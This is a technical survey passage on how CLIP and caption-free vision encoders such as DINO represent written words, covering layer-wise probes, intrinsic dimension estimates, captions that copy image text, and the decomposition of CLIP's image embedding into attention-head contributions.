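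In a CLIP vision transformer, the results for a name and its matching category had an average cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with about zero for random pairs. For 85.5 per cent of the names, the matching category was among the ten closest of the 1,000. The figures hardly changed, to 0.233 and 85.1 per cent, when the researchers used only photographs in which a text detector found no writing, so writing in the test photographs doesn't explain the match.

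A cosine of 0.237 is low for two things that supposedly have the same meaning. Its square is about 0.06, which means that roughly 6 per cent of the word's squared length lies in the direction of the matching category. But the vectors have 768 entries, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. A value of 0.237 would stand out clearly, even among 1,000 candidates. (CLIP's outputs are not spread evenly in all directions, so this comparison is only approximate.)

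Lemesle's measures could easily have missed a component of this size. The matrices included the effect that written words have in common, which Gjølbye and colleagues removed, and the switching rates recorded only which label the model chose. Lemesle's results rule out a representation in which the word "animal" acts like a picture of an animal, but not a weak link between the two. The later experiment used a slightly different CLIP model and took its output just before the final step, which maps that output into the space shared with text, so the link may differ in size in Lemesle's setting.

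Much of the rest of a word's representation seems to reflect its spelling. Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether each of 150 words was closer to a synonym or to a word that differed by one letter. For "torch", these were "flashlight" and "touch". In CLIP, the synonym was closer in only 13 cases. The three nearest neighbours of "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch".

CLIP also captures some of what written words mean, as well as how they are spelled. For 55 per cent of the countries tested, the capital was among the ten words, out of 1,560, that CLIP placed nearest to the country's name, and the nearest word to "germany" was "berlin". In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues turned whole sentences into pictures and trained linear probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probes worked well above chance, and mostly still did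 when the test sentences were in a different font. When the researchers replaced each letter with another according to a fixed rule, which keeps the letter patterns but destroys the meaning, the probes did much worse and failed in other fonts.

Positive or negative sentiment in a sentence has no obvious matching picture, so CLIP's image encoder can represent the meaning of text differently from how it represents objects. The same may be true of much of what it encodes about "dog" or "chair".

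The multimodal neurons could account for some of what the two embeddings share. If a minority of the encoder's neurons respond to both a word and the thing it names, while most respond to only one of them, the two embeddings would have a small positive similarity.

A model can learn such a link without captions. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, learns from images alone, yet its second-largest version had an average cosine of 0.234 in the same test, about the same as CLIP's. DINOv2 and MAE showed no link. Gjølbye and colleagues could not determine where DINOv3 learned the link. They suggest that it came from training images in which words appear beside the things they name or near other words.

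Training can also encourage a shared representation directly. *CLIPPO* (2023) describes a model that uses a single encoder for photographs and for text drawn as pictures, and is trained by comparing the two. The model has half as many parameters as CLIP-type models but classified images almost as well.

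## Reading words layer by layer

Most tests of whether CLIP links written words with pictures use the image encoder's final output, so they can't show where in the network the link arises. Two later teams traced written words through the layers, and both found that meaning becomes clear only near the end. They disagree about what the earlier layers do. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, concluded that vision-language models treat words as visual texture through most of their layers, while Karki and colleagues described a progression from letters through grammar to meaning.

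Karki's team borrowed the distinction between decoding and comprehension from research on how people learn to read. Decoding means recognising written symbols, and comprehension means connecting them with what they stand for. Someone new to English may recognise the word "horse" wherever it appears without knowing that it names an animal.

### Synonyms and look-alike words

Wang and Ma built a dataset of word pairs that are similar in either appearance or meaning, but not both. The pairs are either synonyms, such as "torch" and "flashlight", or paronyms, which look alike but mean different things, such as "torch" and "touch". (These examples come from a similar test by Gjølbye and colleagues.) A layer should place "torch" near "touch" if it organises words by appearance, and near "flashlight" if it organises them by meaning.

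For each layer, they also measured the intrinsic dimension of the representations. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the smallest number of coordinates that can specify a data point without losing much information. A point on a wire coiled in a room has three coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Similarly, a layer's output may have hundreds of entries but vary in only about twenty independent ways.

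A common way to estimate the intrinsic dimension uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbour, and let $\mu=r_2/r_1$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If the points are spread evenly in each small region, the probability that the ratio exceeds $\mu$ is therefore $\mu^{-d}$. Half of the points have a ratio above the median, so

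$$\mu_{\text{median}}^{-d}=\frac{1}{2},\qquad d=\frac{\log 2}{\log \mu_{\text{median}}}$$

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the same formula. It produces these values:

| Median ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1 |
| 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.07 | 10 |
| 1.02 | 35 |
| 1.01 | 70 |

In the last two rows, a change of 0.01 in the ratio doubles the estimate, so high estimates are unreliable. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compared three estimators on four convolutional networks. The estimates from all three rose through the intermediate layers and fell towards the output. The shape of such a curve is more reliable than its height, and ratios close to 1 may have inflated the early peak here.

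Intrinsic dimension can fall as meaning emerges. Valeriani and colleagues studied Image GPT, a transformer that learns from images alone by predicting them piece by piece. Its intrinsic dimension peaked between 25 and 32 in the early layers, depending on the size of the model. About 40 per cent of the way through the layers, it had fallen to about 22. The layers around that low point best represented the categories of ImageNet pictures. One might therefore expect CLIP to extract the meaning of a written word as the dimension falls.

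### Why better accuracy may not mean more meaning

Wang and Ma found only part of this pattern. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy on meaning rose, but Wang and Ma attribute most of the improvement to the model getting better at telling spellings apart.

An example with invented cosine similarities shows how this can happen.

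| Layer | "Torch" and "flashlight" | "Torch" and "touch" |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Later | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Final | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Between the middle layer and the later one, "touch" moves away from "torch", while "flashlight" comes no closer. A model that had been confusing "torch" with "touch" would make fewer mistakes about what the word means without having learned anything about torches. "Torch" and "flashlight" become close only in the final layer of the example.

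Wang and Ma found clear differences of meaning only in the final block, specifically in its last few layers. They argue that this contradicts the common assumption that networks build up meaning gradually.

A falling intrinsic dimension is therefore poor evidence that a layer represents meaning when the pictures show words. A layer that kept the letters but discarded their font, size and position would also reduce the number of ways its output varies. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that the dimension falls after the parts of CLIP's layers that process each position separately. This suggests that these parts compress or discard information, but we can't tell from the fall alone what kind of information they discard.

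Wang and Ma also fine-tuned the model's final block, which made the model more robust to typographic attacks. This links the final block to the attacks more directly than a measurement does, but the improvement may come from something the block learned during fine-tuning.

Gjølbye and colleagues provide independent evidence that, even at the end of CLIP's image encoder, the similarity between words depends mostly on spelling. For 85 per cent of the words tested, a word that differed by one letter was among the ten nearest of 1,560, while a synonym was among the ten nearest for only 20 per cent. In language models that received the same vocabulary as text, a synonym was among the ten nearest for 69 to 74 per cent. The researchers also compared words such as "disappear" with a synonym ("vanish") and with the similarly spelled word that it negates ("appear"). CLIP placed the synonym closer in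 only one of 35 cases.

### Training on photographs and testing on words

Karki and colleagues compared words with photographs instead of with other words. They took 50 photographs from each of 143 categories in Caltech-256, a collection of object pictures. They also made pictures of the category names, varying the font, size and background. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to sort the photographs by category and tested it on the pictures of the names. They then trained on the names and tested on the photographs, and averaged the two results.

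If a probe trained only on photographs correctly labels a picture of the word "horse", the layer must represent the word and photographs of horses in partly the same way. For comparison, the team also trained and tested probes on photographs alone and on words alone.

Their tasks have different numbers of possible answers, so they rescaled each accuracy using the accuracy of random guessing. They call the result the percentage accuracy gain (PAG):

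$$\text{PAG}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}$$

A PAG of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and a PAG of 1 means it is always right. Suppose a probe is right 70 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, chance is 25 per cent and the PAG is 45/75, or 0.60. With 143 possible answers, chance is 0.7 per cent and the same accuracy gives a PAG of 0.70.

In CLIP, the scores began to rise at different depths, where 0 is the input and 1 is the last layer:

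| Trained on | Tested on | Depth where scores rise in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | From 0.4 |
| Words | Words | From 0.6 |
| One of the two | The other | After 0.9 |

In a network with 40 layers, a depth of 0.9 is layer 36. The order was the same for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The link appeared just as late when Karki and colleagues looked for the most similar picture of the other kind instead of using probes.

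They suggest that the link depends on CLIP first learning to recognise both objects and words. The order fits this explanation, but a simpler one is that CLIP's training compares only the final embedding with the caption, so we would expect a photograph of a horse and the word "horse" to have similar representations in the last layers anyway.

The probe test could also miss a weak link in earlier layers. All pictures of words have something in common that photographs lack, which the previous section wrote as $\mathbf{t}$. If $\mathbf{w}_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant that a photograph-trained probe has learned for category $c$, its score for a picture of a word is roughly

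$$\mathbf{w}_c\cdot(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{m}_{\text{word}})+b_c$$

The term $\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{t}$ differs from one category to another. It could therefore push most words towards the same few categories, whatever they say.

Gjølbye and colleagues removed the common part before comparing names with categories, and still found the link only at CLIP's last layer. There, the matching category was among the ten closest of 1,000 for 85.5 per cent of the names, compared with at most 5.5 per cent at any earlier depth they measured. The late appearance in Karki's results is therefore probably not an artefact of the probes.

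### "Horse" and "house"

To check whether CLIP was relying on a rough impression of the letters, Karki and colleagues put together 90 pairs of a category name and an unrelated word that differs by one letter, such as "horse" and "house" or "goose" and "noose". For each photograph, they calculated how much more similar it was to the correct word than to the look-alike:

$$\Delta=\cos(\text{photograph},\text{``horse''})-\cos(\text{photograph},\text{``house''})$$

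In the early and middle layers, photographs were about equally similar to both words. In CLIP's deepest layers, both similarities fell, but similarity to the correct word fell less. Karki and colleagues take this as evidence that the late layers do more than match letters.

This is compatible with Gjølbye's finding that CLIP places "torch" closer to "touch" than to "flashlight", because the two tests differ in difficulty. If a word's representation is the sum of a large part for its spelling and a small part for its meaning, two words with similar spellings would share most of the large part, so they would be closer than two words that share only a meaning. A photograph of a horse with no writing in it would have little in common with the spelling part of either "horse" or "house", so even a small difference in the meaning part can decide which word is closer.

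The same reasoning may explain much of why Wang and Ma disagree with Karki's team. Wang and Ma compare one word with another, so spelling can dominate the comparison even if the model has also learned some meaning. Karki's test with photographs largely removes spelling from the comparison.

The test doesn't rule out association. A model trained on many pictures of horses with the exact word "horse" nearby could pass without having learned anything else about horses. Karki and colleagues mention this possibility as a reason for the control, but a look-alike word such as "house" can expose only an imprecise link, because it would rarely appear near pictures of horses.

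### Probes for letters, grammar and meaning

The team also trained probes on pictures of words alone, to find out which properties of a word they could read from each layer.

| Level | What the probe had to identify | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Whether the word contains a given letter | 200 words for each of 26 letters |
| Letters | Which of four ranges the word's length falls in | 1,200 words |
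| Grammar | Noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Up to 800 words |
| Grammar | The same for a circled word in a short phrase | Up to 2,000 phrases |
| Meaning | One of ten categories, such as animal, tool or vehicle | Up to 500 words |
| Meaning | Abstract or concrete | 1,000 words |

A probe can predict a word's length from the width of the writing alone, without recognising letters. Karki and colleagues therefore repeated the length test with plain rectangles as wide as the words and subtracted the rectangles' score. They did the same in the test of abstract versus concrete words, because abstract words tend to be longer, and also matched the two groups for length. When they shuffled the labels, the probes stayed near chance, so memorisation can't explain the scores.

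In CLIP, information about letters appeared in the early layers and information about grammar peaked in the middle ones. Information about meaning became strong only about 90% of the way through the network, where the link with photographs also appeared. Researchers have found a similar order in language models that process ordinary text. DINO and MAE scored high on letters, lower on grammar, and almost zero on meaning.

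Some of the grammar score may come from spelling. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", and Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that detects the ending "-ing". Karki's team left out words such as "the" and "of" because their form alone identifies their class, but they didn't control for endings in the same way. The test with phrases gave a similar pattern, and it used words that can belong to more than one class, which makes endings less useful.

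Abstract words have typical endings too, such as "-ness" and "-tion". The ten categories are better evidence of meaning, because nothing in the spelling of "otter" suggests an animal. The probes also had to classify words they had not seen in training.

### Number, size and direction

Karki and colleagues tested whether the image encoder can also match pictures with written descriptions of relations. They composed pictures from photographs of 20 kinds of fruit and matched them with images of short written descriptions, which gave a number ("3 apples"), a size ("tiny orange") or a direction ("apple right of banana"). They measured Recall@1, the share of searches in which the most similar candidate is a correct match, and averaged it over searches from picture to description and from description to picture.

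CLIP scored well above chance in its deepest layers on all three tests, though the scores were low overall. It did best with number, then size, then direction. DINO and MAE stayed near chance throughout.

CLIP could score above chance without understanding the relation. The number test has 80 possible labels, combining 20 fruits with the numbers one to four, so random guessing would be right 1.25 per cent of the time. A model that recognised the fruit and guessed the number would be right 25 per cent of the time. The same applies to size, which also has four values, so low scores that beat chance on either test could come entirely from recognising the fruit.

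For direction, the 20 fruits form 380 ordered pairs, and with four possible directions for each pair, there are 1,520 labels. A model that recognised both fruits but ignored their arrangement would be guessing among eight labels. It would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, about 190 times as often as a model guessing among all the labels. "Apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple" describe the same picture but count as different labels, so even a perfect model would be right only about half the time.

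CLIP's weakness with direction may therefore be partly due to the test. Karki and colleagues suggest another cause, that web captions rarely specify directions. Either way, their scores are much weaker evidence that CLIP links words to relations than the other experiments are that it links single words to objects.

### A larger model without captions

At about a billion parameters, only CLIP linked words with photographs. DINO and MAE recognised both objects and words well by 60 to 70% of the way through their layers. But a probe trained on either objects or words did no better than chance on the other, so recognising both is not enough to link them.

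This comparison is fairer than most because all three models learned from images in the same web collection, MetaCLIP, which researchers assembled to reproduce CLIP's training data. Fan, Tong and colleagues trained the DINO and MAE models on two billion MetaCLIP images without the captions (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025).

A DINO model with seven billion parameters did develop the link in its deep layers. Compared with the smaller DINO models, it separated words from their look-alikes better and progressed more clearly from letters to meaning. It also showed some ability in the fruit tests, though less than CLIP. Like DINOv3, it connected written words with what they stand for without learning from captions.

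The larger model also had more training, so its size may not be the reason. Karki and colleagues say that its dataset had eight billion images and the smaller models' had two billion. But Fan and colleagues, who trained it, describe eight billion examples drawn from the same two billion unique images, so it saw each image about four times on average.

Two other comparisons suggest that the extra training mattered. Two models trained on the same two billion images, one with 300 million parameters and the other with two billion, differed mainly in how well they represented letters. Neither developed much of a link with photographs, and both became worse at recognising words in their deepest layers. Fan and colleagues kept the model at seven billion parameters and increased the training examples from one billion to eight billion. They then connected the encoder to a language model and asked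 it questions about images. Only the results on questions about text and charts kept improving over the whole range.

Karki and colleagues also tested whether more writing in the training images could make up for a smaller model. They used two versions of the two-billion-parameter DINO trained on filtered images. One filter kept the 50.3 per cent of images that contained text, and the other kept only 1.3 per cent, mostly documents, charts and tables. Both versions could still recognise words in the last layers, where the unfiltered version had lost some of that ability. The link with photographs improved only modestly and stayed well below that of CLIP or the seven-billion-parameter DINO.

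Gjølbye and colleagues confirm that Fan's billion-parameter DINO has no measurable link between names and their categories, with an average cosine of 0.001. They also found that a larger model can have a weaker link than a smaller one, which they could not explain. The largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion parameters, had an average cosine of 0.120, while the second largest, which had learned by imitating it, had 0.234.

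The team also fine-tuned ten of the models trained without captions, using captioned photographs that contained no writing. With four pictures per word, the share of words with a synonym among their ten nearest neighbours rose from about 2 to 11 per cent in the second-largest DINOv3. The other nine models hardly changed. Captions may therefore strengthen a model's existing links more easily than they create new ones, although the team could not tell whether the fine-tuned DINOv3 had learned new relations.

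### Two readings of the last layers

Wang and Ma agree with Karki's team that spelling matters most through much of the network and that clear signs of meaning come late. Karki's team says its results partly support Wang and Ma's doubts. The two groups disagree about the last layers, where Karki's team sees increasingly organised meaning and Wang and Ma attribute most of the improvement to better recognition of spelling.

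Gjølbye's results don't fit either account perfectly. Gjølbye took 384 nouns from six categories, such as animals, food and plants, and measured what share of each noun's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own category. In CLIP, this share rose from the middle layers onwards and reached 29.7 per cent at the end, compared with 18.3 per cent in an untrained network and 71 per cent in language models. So some grouping by meaning begins well before the final block, contrary to what Wang and Ma found, but it is still weak at the end.

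CLIP began to find the capitals of countries only at its last layer. Meaning may therefore emerge gradually or suddenly depending on the kind being tested. Broad categories such as "animal" seem to develop over many layers, while specific facts and links to pictures appear at the end.

None of these measurements shows that CLIP uses the link when it classifies a picture. Karki and colleagues acknowledge this limit for probes, and it also applies to distances between representations.

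## How CLIP learns to read from captioned images

CLIP's ability to read must come from the pictures and captions it trained on. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) traces it to captions that repeat the words in the picture. A model can match such a caption with its picture by reading those words, even if it recognises nothing else in the picture.

### How often captions repeat the writing

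OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Lin and colleagues studied LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web that other groups have used to train CLIP models. They ran a text-spotting program on every image and compared the words it found with those in the caption. They did the same for CC12M, a smaller collection.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
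| Images that contain text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Caption words that also appear in the image | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| The same, counting near matches | 30.5% | 16.8% |
| Caption words that also appear, in images with text only | 28.2% | 15.9% |

The near matches allow for words that the program misspelled. In LAION-2B, about 61 per cent of the images with text had a caption that exactly repeated at least one word in the image.

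LAION-2B and CC12M differ partly because of CLIP itself. LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a cosine similarity of at least 0.28, and pairs whose captions repeat words in the image tend to score high. CC12M used fixed rules instead. LAION-2B may therefore contain more copied captions than OpenAI's training data. Filtering with a model that reads may also make later models read more. When tested on pictures of single words, a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B had an average cosine similarity of 0.368 with the matching text, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model, but the LAION-2B model had also trained on about five times as many pairs.

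In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) checked by hand what connected the picture with its caption in 500 LAION pairs, which an automatic count can't show. In 20.7 per cent of the pairs, many of them book covers, only the writing in the picture matched the caption. In another 19.1 per cent, both the writing and the rest of the picture matched it. For the first group, reading is the only general way to lower the training loss.

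### What copying does to the loss

One caption in LAION-2B is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and the program found the first four words in the picture. Suppose this pair is in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and 33 of the captions describe mugs. The picture adds $-\log p$ to the image-to-text half of the loss, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the right caption. The table assumes that a model divides the probability evenly among captions it can't tell apart, and the 99 per cent figure is invented.

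| What the model can do | Probability of the right caption | Loss from this picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 32,768 | 10.4 |
| Recognise a mug, but not read | 1 in 33 | 3.5 |
| Read the slogan, but not recognise a mug | 99% | 0.01 |

Reading works better here because many products are mugs but few have this slogan. It also leaves the model little reason to learn what a mug looks like. If $s$ is the score of the right caption, then

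$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-(1-p)$$

so the push to raise that score shrinks to a hundredth of its maximum when $p$ reaches 99 per cent. The model still has to recognise mugs in pictures without writing, which is why copying doesn't replace recognition altogether.

Lin and colleagues tested how much OpenAI's CLIP relies on copied words by painting over them in LAION images with the surrounding pixels. This lowered the average cosine between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.334, so damage to the picture explains little of the drop. CLIP multiplies the cosine by 100, so the 0.035 difference between the two results changes the odds of the right caption against a wrong one about thirtyfold, if the wrong one's score stays the same. For some images, painting over the words raised the cosine because the writing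 had nothing to do with the caption.

### A clue added on purpose

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested what happens when every picture and its captions share an easy clue. They gave each picture in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, its own number, drew it on the picture in handwritten digits, and added it to the captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pictures and captions.

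With the numbers present, the model matched pictures and captions perfectly. Without them, it ranked a correct caption first for 13.6 per cent of the pictures, compared with 63.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse than CLIP had before fine-tuning, so it had lost some of its ability to match captions to the content of pictures. A smaller model trained from scratch fell from 42.2 per cent to zero.

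When the team put numbers on only the pictures or only the captions, CLIP's scores did not drop. The numbers therefore did harm by making pictures and captions too easy to match, not by covering part of the picture. Two methods meant to prevent such shortcuts recovered part of the loss, raising the score from about 13.6 per cent to 23.4 per cent at best.

The matching symbols are a much stronger clue than CLIP finds in web data, where the image and caption share a word in only about a third of LAION-2B's pairs. The result shows that contrastive training can make a model ignore the content of pictures and match symbols instead, but it doesn't show how much this happens in ordinary training.

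### Training on filtered captions

Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B. These are the zero-shot ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.0% |
| Images without text | 40.9% |
| Images with text | 12.9% |
| Images with text, no caption words repeated | 34.9% |
| Images with text, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 5.5% |
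| Images with text, all caption words repeated | 1.7% |

Every image in the last three selections contains text, but when the captions repeated none of that text, the model did almost as well as it did with random pairs. Captions that copy the text, rather than the text itself, make the data poor for learning to recognise objects. However, the selections may also differ in what their images show, since captions that only repeat the text often belong to book covers or posters.

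Models trained on images containing text were the best at matching pictures of words with the right text. Raising the share of caption words copied from the image did not improve this further, perhaps because fully copied captions are shorter. Training BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on three million image-caption pairs with text in the image instead of three million without raised its accuracy on questions about writing from 13.7 to 19.1 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 71.2 to 68.9 per cent.

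As a remedy, the researchers removed every image in which the program found text and trained a model on 107 million of the remaining pairs. Its average cosine between a picture of a word and the matching text was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP, but the new model had about a quarter as much training data.

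Maini and colleagues filtered less drastically. They masked the writing in each image, recomputed the cosine similarity between image and caption, and dropped the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. This keeps a picture of a bottle labelled "vintage wine" if the bottle still looks like wine without the label. Filtering a pool of 64 million pairs this way raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3 to 32.5 per cent. Removing every image whose text overlapped with the caption raised it only to 29.1 per cent.

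### When reading appears

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* that CLIP learns copying late in training, though an easy shortcut would be expected to appear early. They trained CLIP vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion image-text pairs from the web, in batches of 16,384. The three main runs covered 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion examples, and the team saved 32 versions of the model during each.

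The test used 3,000 captions. For each one, an image generator made two pictures, one of the scene and one of the caption as written text. The test measured how often the model ranked the right match first.

| Ability | When it develops | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Improves steadily from the start | About 40% when reading appears |
| Matching a picture of a written caption with the caption | Appears abruptly at about 200 million examples | Above 70% |
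| Matching a picture of a written caption with the scene | Appears later and grows slowly | About 10% after a billion examples |

The models learned to read after about 200 million examples, however long the training run was. At about the same point, a caption's embedding became closer to a picture of the caption's own words than to a picture of the scene it described. Typographic attacks depend on this bias towards text. A larger vision transformer developed the abilities in the same order but matched written captions with scenes about 20 per cent of the time.

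Park and colleagues suggest that contrastive training favours general content first and symbols later. The mug example fits this. Recognising a mug already removes two thirds of the loss, and even detecting its rough shape helps. Reading helps little until the image encoder can tell letters apart and its output agrees with the text encoder's for the same string. Copying is therefore not easy to learn, although it is a shortcut in that it avoids recognising the object.

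The jump may be less sudden than it looks. The test counts only the cases where the model ranks the right caption first, so moving that caption from rank 500 to rank 5 doesn't change the score. In the longest run, the saved versions were also 40 million examples apart, so a gradual improvement between two of them could look like a jump.

The scores for matching text with scenes may be low partly because all pictures of text have something in common, and a scene close to that common part would rank high for every caption. The order of the two abilities still makes sense, because training never compares two pictures.

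The team also tested 114 public CLIP models, and the ability to read again appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of about 40 per cent. But recognising objects well doesn't seem to be enough for a model to learn to read, since the model that Lin and colleagues trained on images without text passed that level but matched written words poorly.

The timing may also explain a puzzling result from Maini and colleagues, who started with 180,000 captioned photographs and measured the effect of adding others. Photographs with their own caption written across them helped as much as clean ones, even though a model could match them to their captions just by reading. Unrelated pictures with a caption written on them did as much harm as pictures with the wrong caption. Both results would make sense if models trained on so little data had not yet learned to read.

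### Captions or text-rich images

A model could also learn to read because web images contain a lot of writing. To separate this effect from that of captions, Liu and colleagues took their CLIP and DINO models, which were trained on the same images, connected each to a language model and asked questions about pictures. On questions that required reading, the system with CLIP got 47.5 per cent right and the one with DINO got 40.0 per cent. On the other three groups of questions, their scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. With another language model, CLIP's lead in reading fell to 3.8 points.

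Both models in this study were trained on images with the same amount of writing, so the gap between them measures the combined effect of captions and the other differences between the two methods. It does not isolate what text-rich images contribute, although Karki and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. Fan and colleagues did vary the images. They compared their two-billion-parameter DINO models, including the two trained on filtered images, with a CLIP model of the same size. Each DINO model was trained on two billion examples, so training on the filtered sets meant repeating images.

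| Model | Training images | All questions on text and charts | Charts only | OCRBench, a reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| DINO | All | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| DINO | The 50.3% with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| DINO | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 |

Training on images with more writing in them made up for most of the lack of captions. The last DINO model scored higher than CLIP overall, mainly because of charts and documents, though CLIP still scored higher on OCRBench. A model can therefore learn to read without captions. Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images, so the table doesn't show what captions would add to text-rich data.

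### Whether copying explains associated words

Captions that copy the words in an image are a good explanation for why the "iPod" label misleads CLIP, because CLIP learns from them to match a written word with the same word in a prompt. They also explain why misspellings such as "senors" work, since similar strings of letters should have similar embeddings.

They don't directly explain why "meow" makes a model answer "Siamese cat", or why "retirement" makes it answer "senior". Qraitem and colleagues attribute such attacks to a wider range of pairings in web data, including products that appear with their branding.

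The uncopied part of a caption could supply the link. In LAION-2B's images with text, captions repeat some of the writing but usually add other words. Suppose that the embedding of a caption is roughly a sum $\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{o}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the copied words and $\mathbf{o}$ for the rest. Training raises

$$\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{o})=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{o}$$

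for the image embedding $\mathbf{x}$. If many pictures with "meow" written on them have captions that also mention cats, the writing becomes evidence for "cat" as well as for "meow". This could happen even if the captions never repeated "meow". Removing copied captions might therefore weaken attacks that use the category name while leaving those with associated words largely intact.

Lin and colleagues trained models that could test this, using images that contain text but whose captions repeat none of it, but they measured only the models' reading and general accuracy. Qraitem and colleagues found that models trained on DataComp were only slightly less vulnerable than models trained on LAION. That comparison can't separate the two explanations, because DataComp's filtering probably lets through many captions that copy text from the image. Copying also can't be the only source of links between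 words and things, since the seven-billion-parameter DINO model formed them without captions.

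## Attention heads and features described in words

Copied captions help explain why CLIP learns to read, but not which parts of the network recognise a word, a colour or a place. Goh's team labelled neurons by hand, which takes too long for a whole network. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes an automatic method that records how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a collection and uses CLIP to score the same images against a list of concepts. It then labels the neuron with the concept whose scores best match the neuron's responses.

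Such a label describes what activates a neuron, not what the neuron adds to the image embedding. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt instead split the embedding into the contributions of layers, attention heads and image patches, then searched for sentences that describe what each head contributes.

### The embedding as a sum

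Each part of a vision transformer adds its output to the class token's vector, so the image embedding $\mathbf{e}$ is a sum:

$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{c}_0+\sum_{l}\mathbf{m}_l+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathbf{c}_{i,l,h}$$

Here $\mathbf{c}_0$ comes from the class token's starting state, and $\mathbf{m}_l$ from the small network in layer $l$ that processes each position separately. The last term is what head $h$ of layer $l$ brings to the class token from image position $i$:

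$$\mathbf{c}_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}\,\mathbf{z}_i^{l-1}$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds the content of that position, $\alpha$ is the weight the head gives it, $W$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head, and $P$ maps the result into the space CLIP shares between images and text. (CLIP also normalises the vector before this last step, and the team adjusts the terms to allow for that.)

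Every term lies in the shared space, so its dot product with a prompt's embedding gives its contribution to the score for that prompt, apart from a scaling factor shared by all terms. Adding up the terms for one head or one patch gives the contribution of that head or patch.

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, which removes any variation in those terms between images. They first replaced the terms from all the small networks at once, in three CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points in ViT-L/14, 1.7 in the larger ViT-H/14 and 3.2 in the smaller ViT-B/16.

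The last four attention layers matter much more. Replacing the contributions of all the earlier attention layers with their averages hardly changed accuracy, but doing the same to the last four as well reduced it drastically. In ViT-L/14, these four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads.

The earlier layers may still be essential, because the test removes only what a layer adds directly to the final embedding. Later layers still receive its output. For example, a middle layer could recognise the letters on a sign, and a late head could then carry the result to the class token.

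### Choosing sentences for a head

The team collected 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general image descriptions and then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours. An algorithm called TextSpan selects the sentences that best account for how a head's output varies from image to image.

Let $\mathbf{c}_k$ be the head's output for image $k$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ the text embedding of sentence $j$, restricted to the directions that the head's outputs use. TextSpan first selects the sentence whose dot product with the outputs varies most across images:

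$$j^*=\arg\max_j\;\mathrm{Var}_k\left(\mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}_j\right)$$

It then removes that sentence's direction from every output,

$$\mathbf{c}_k\leftarrow\mathbf{c}_k-\frac{\mathbf{c}_k\cdot\mathbf{r}_{j^*}}{\|\mathbf{r}_{j^*}\|^2}\,\mathbf{r}_{j^*}$$

does the same to the other sentences, and starts again. Without the removal step, a colour head might get a list of sentences about red. Once one of them has accounted for redness, a sentence about crimson adds little, and TextSpan selects something else.

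For some heads in ViT-L/14, the first few sentences clearly concern one property:

| Role | Some of the head's first five sentences |
|---|---|
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Kind of place | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
| Geographic location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
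| Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
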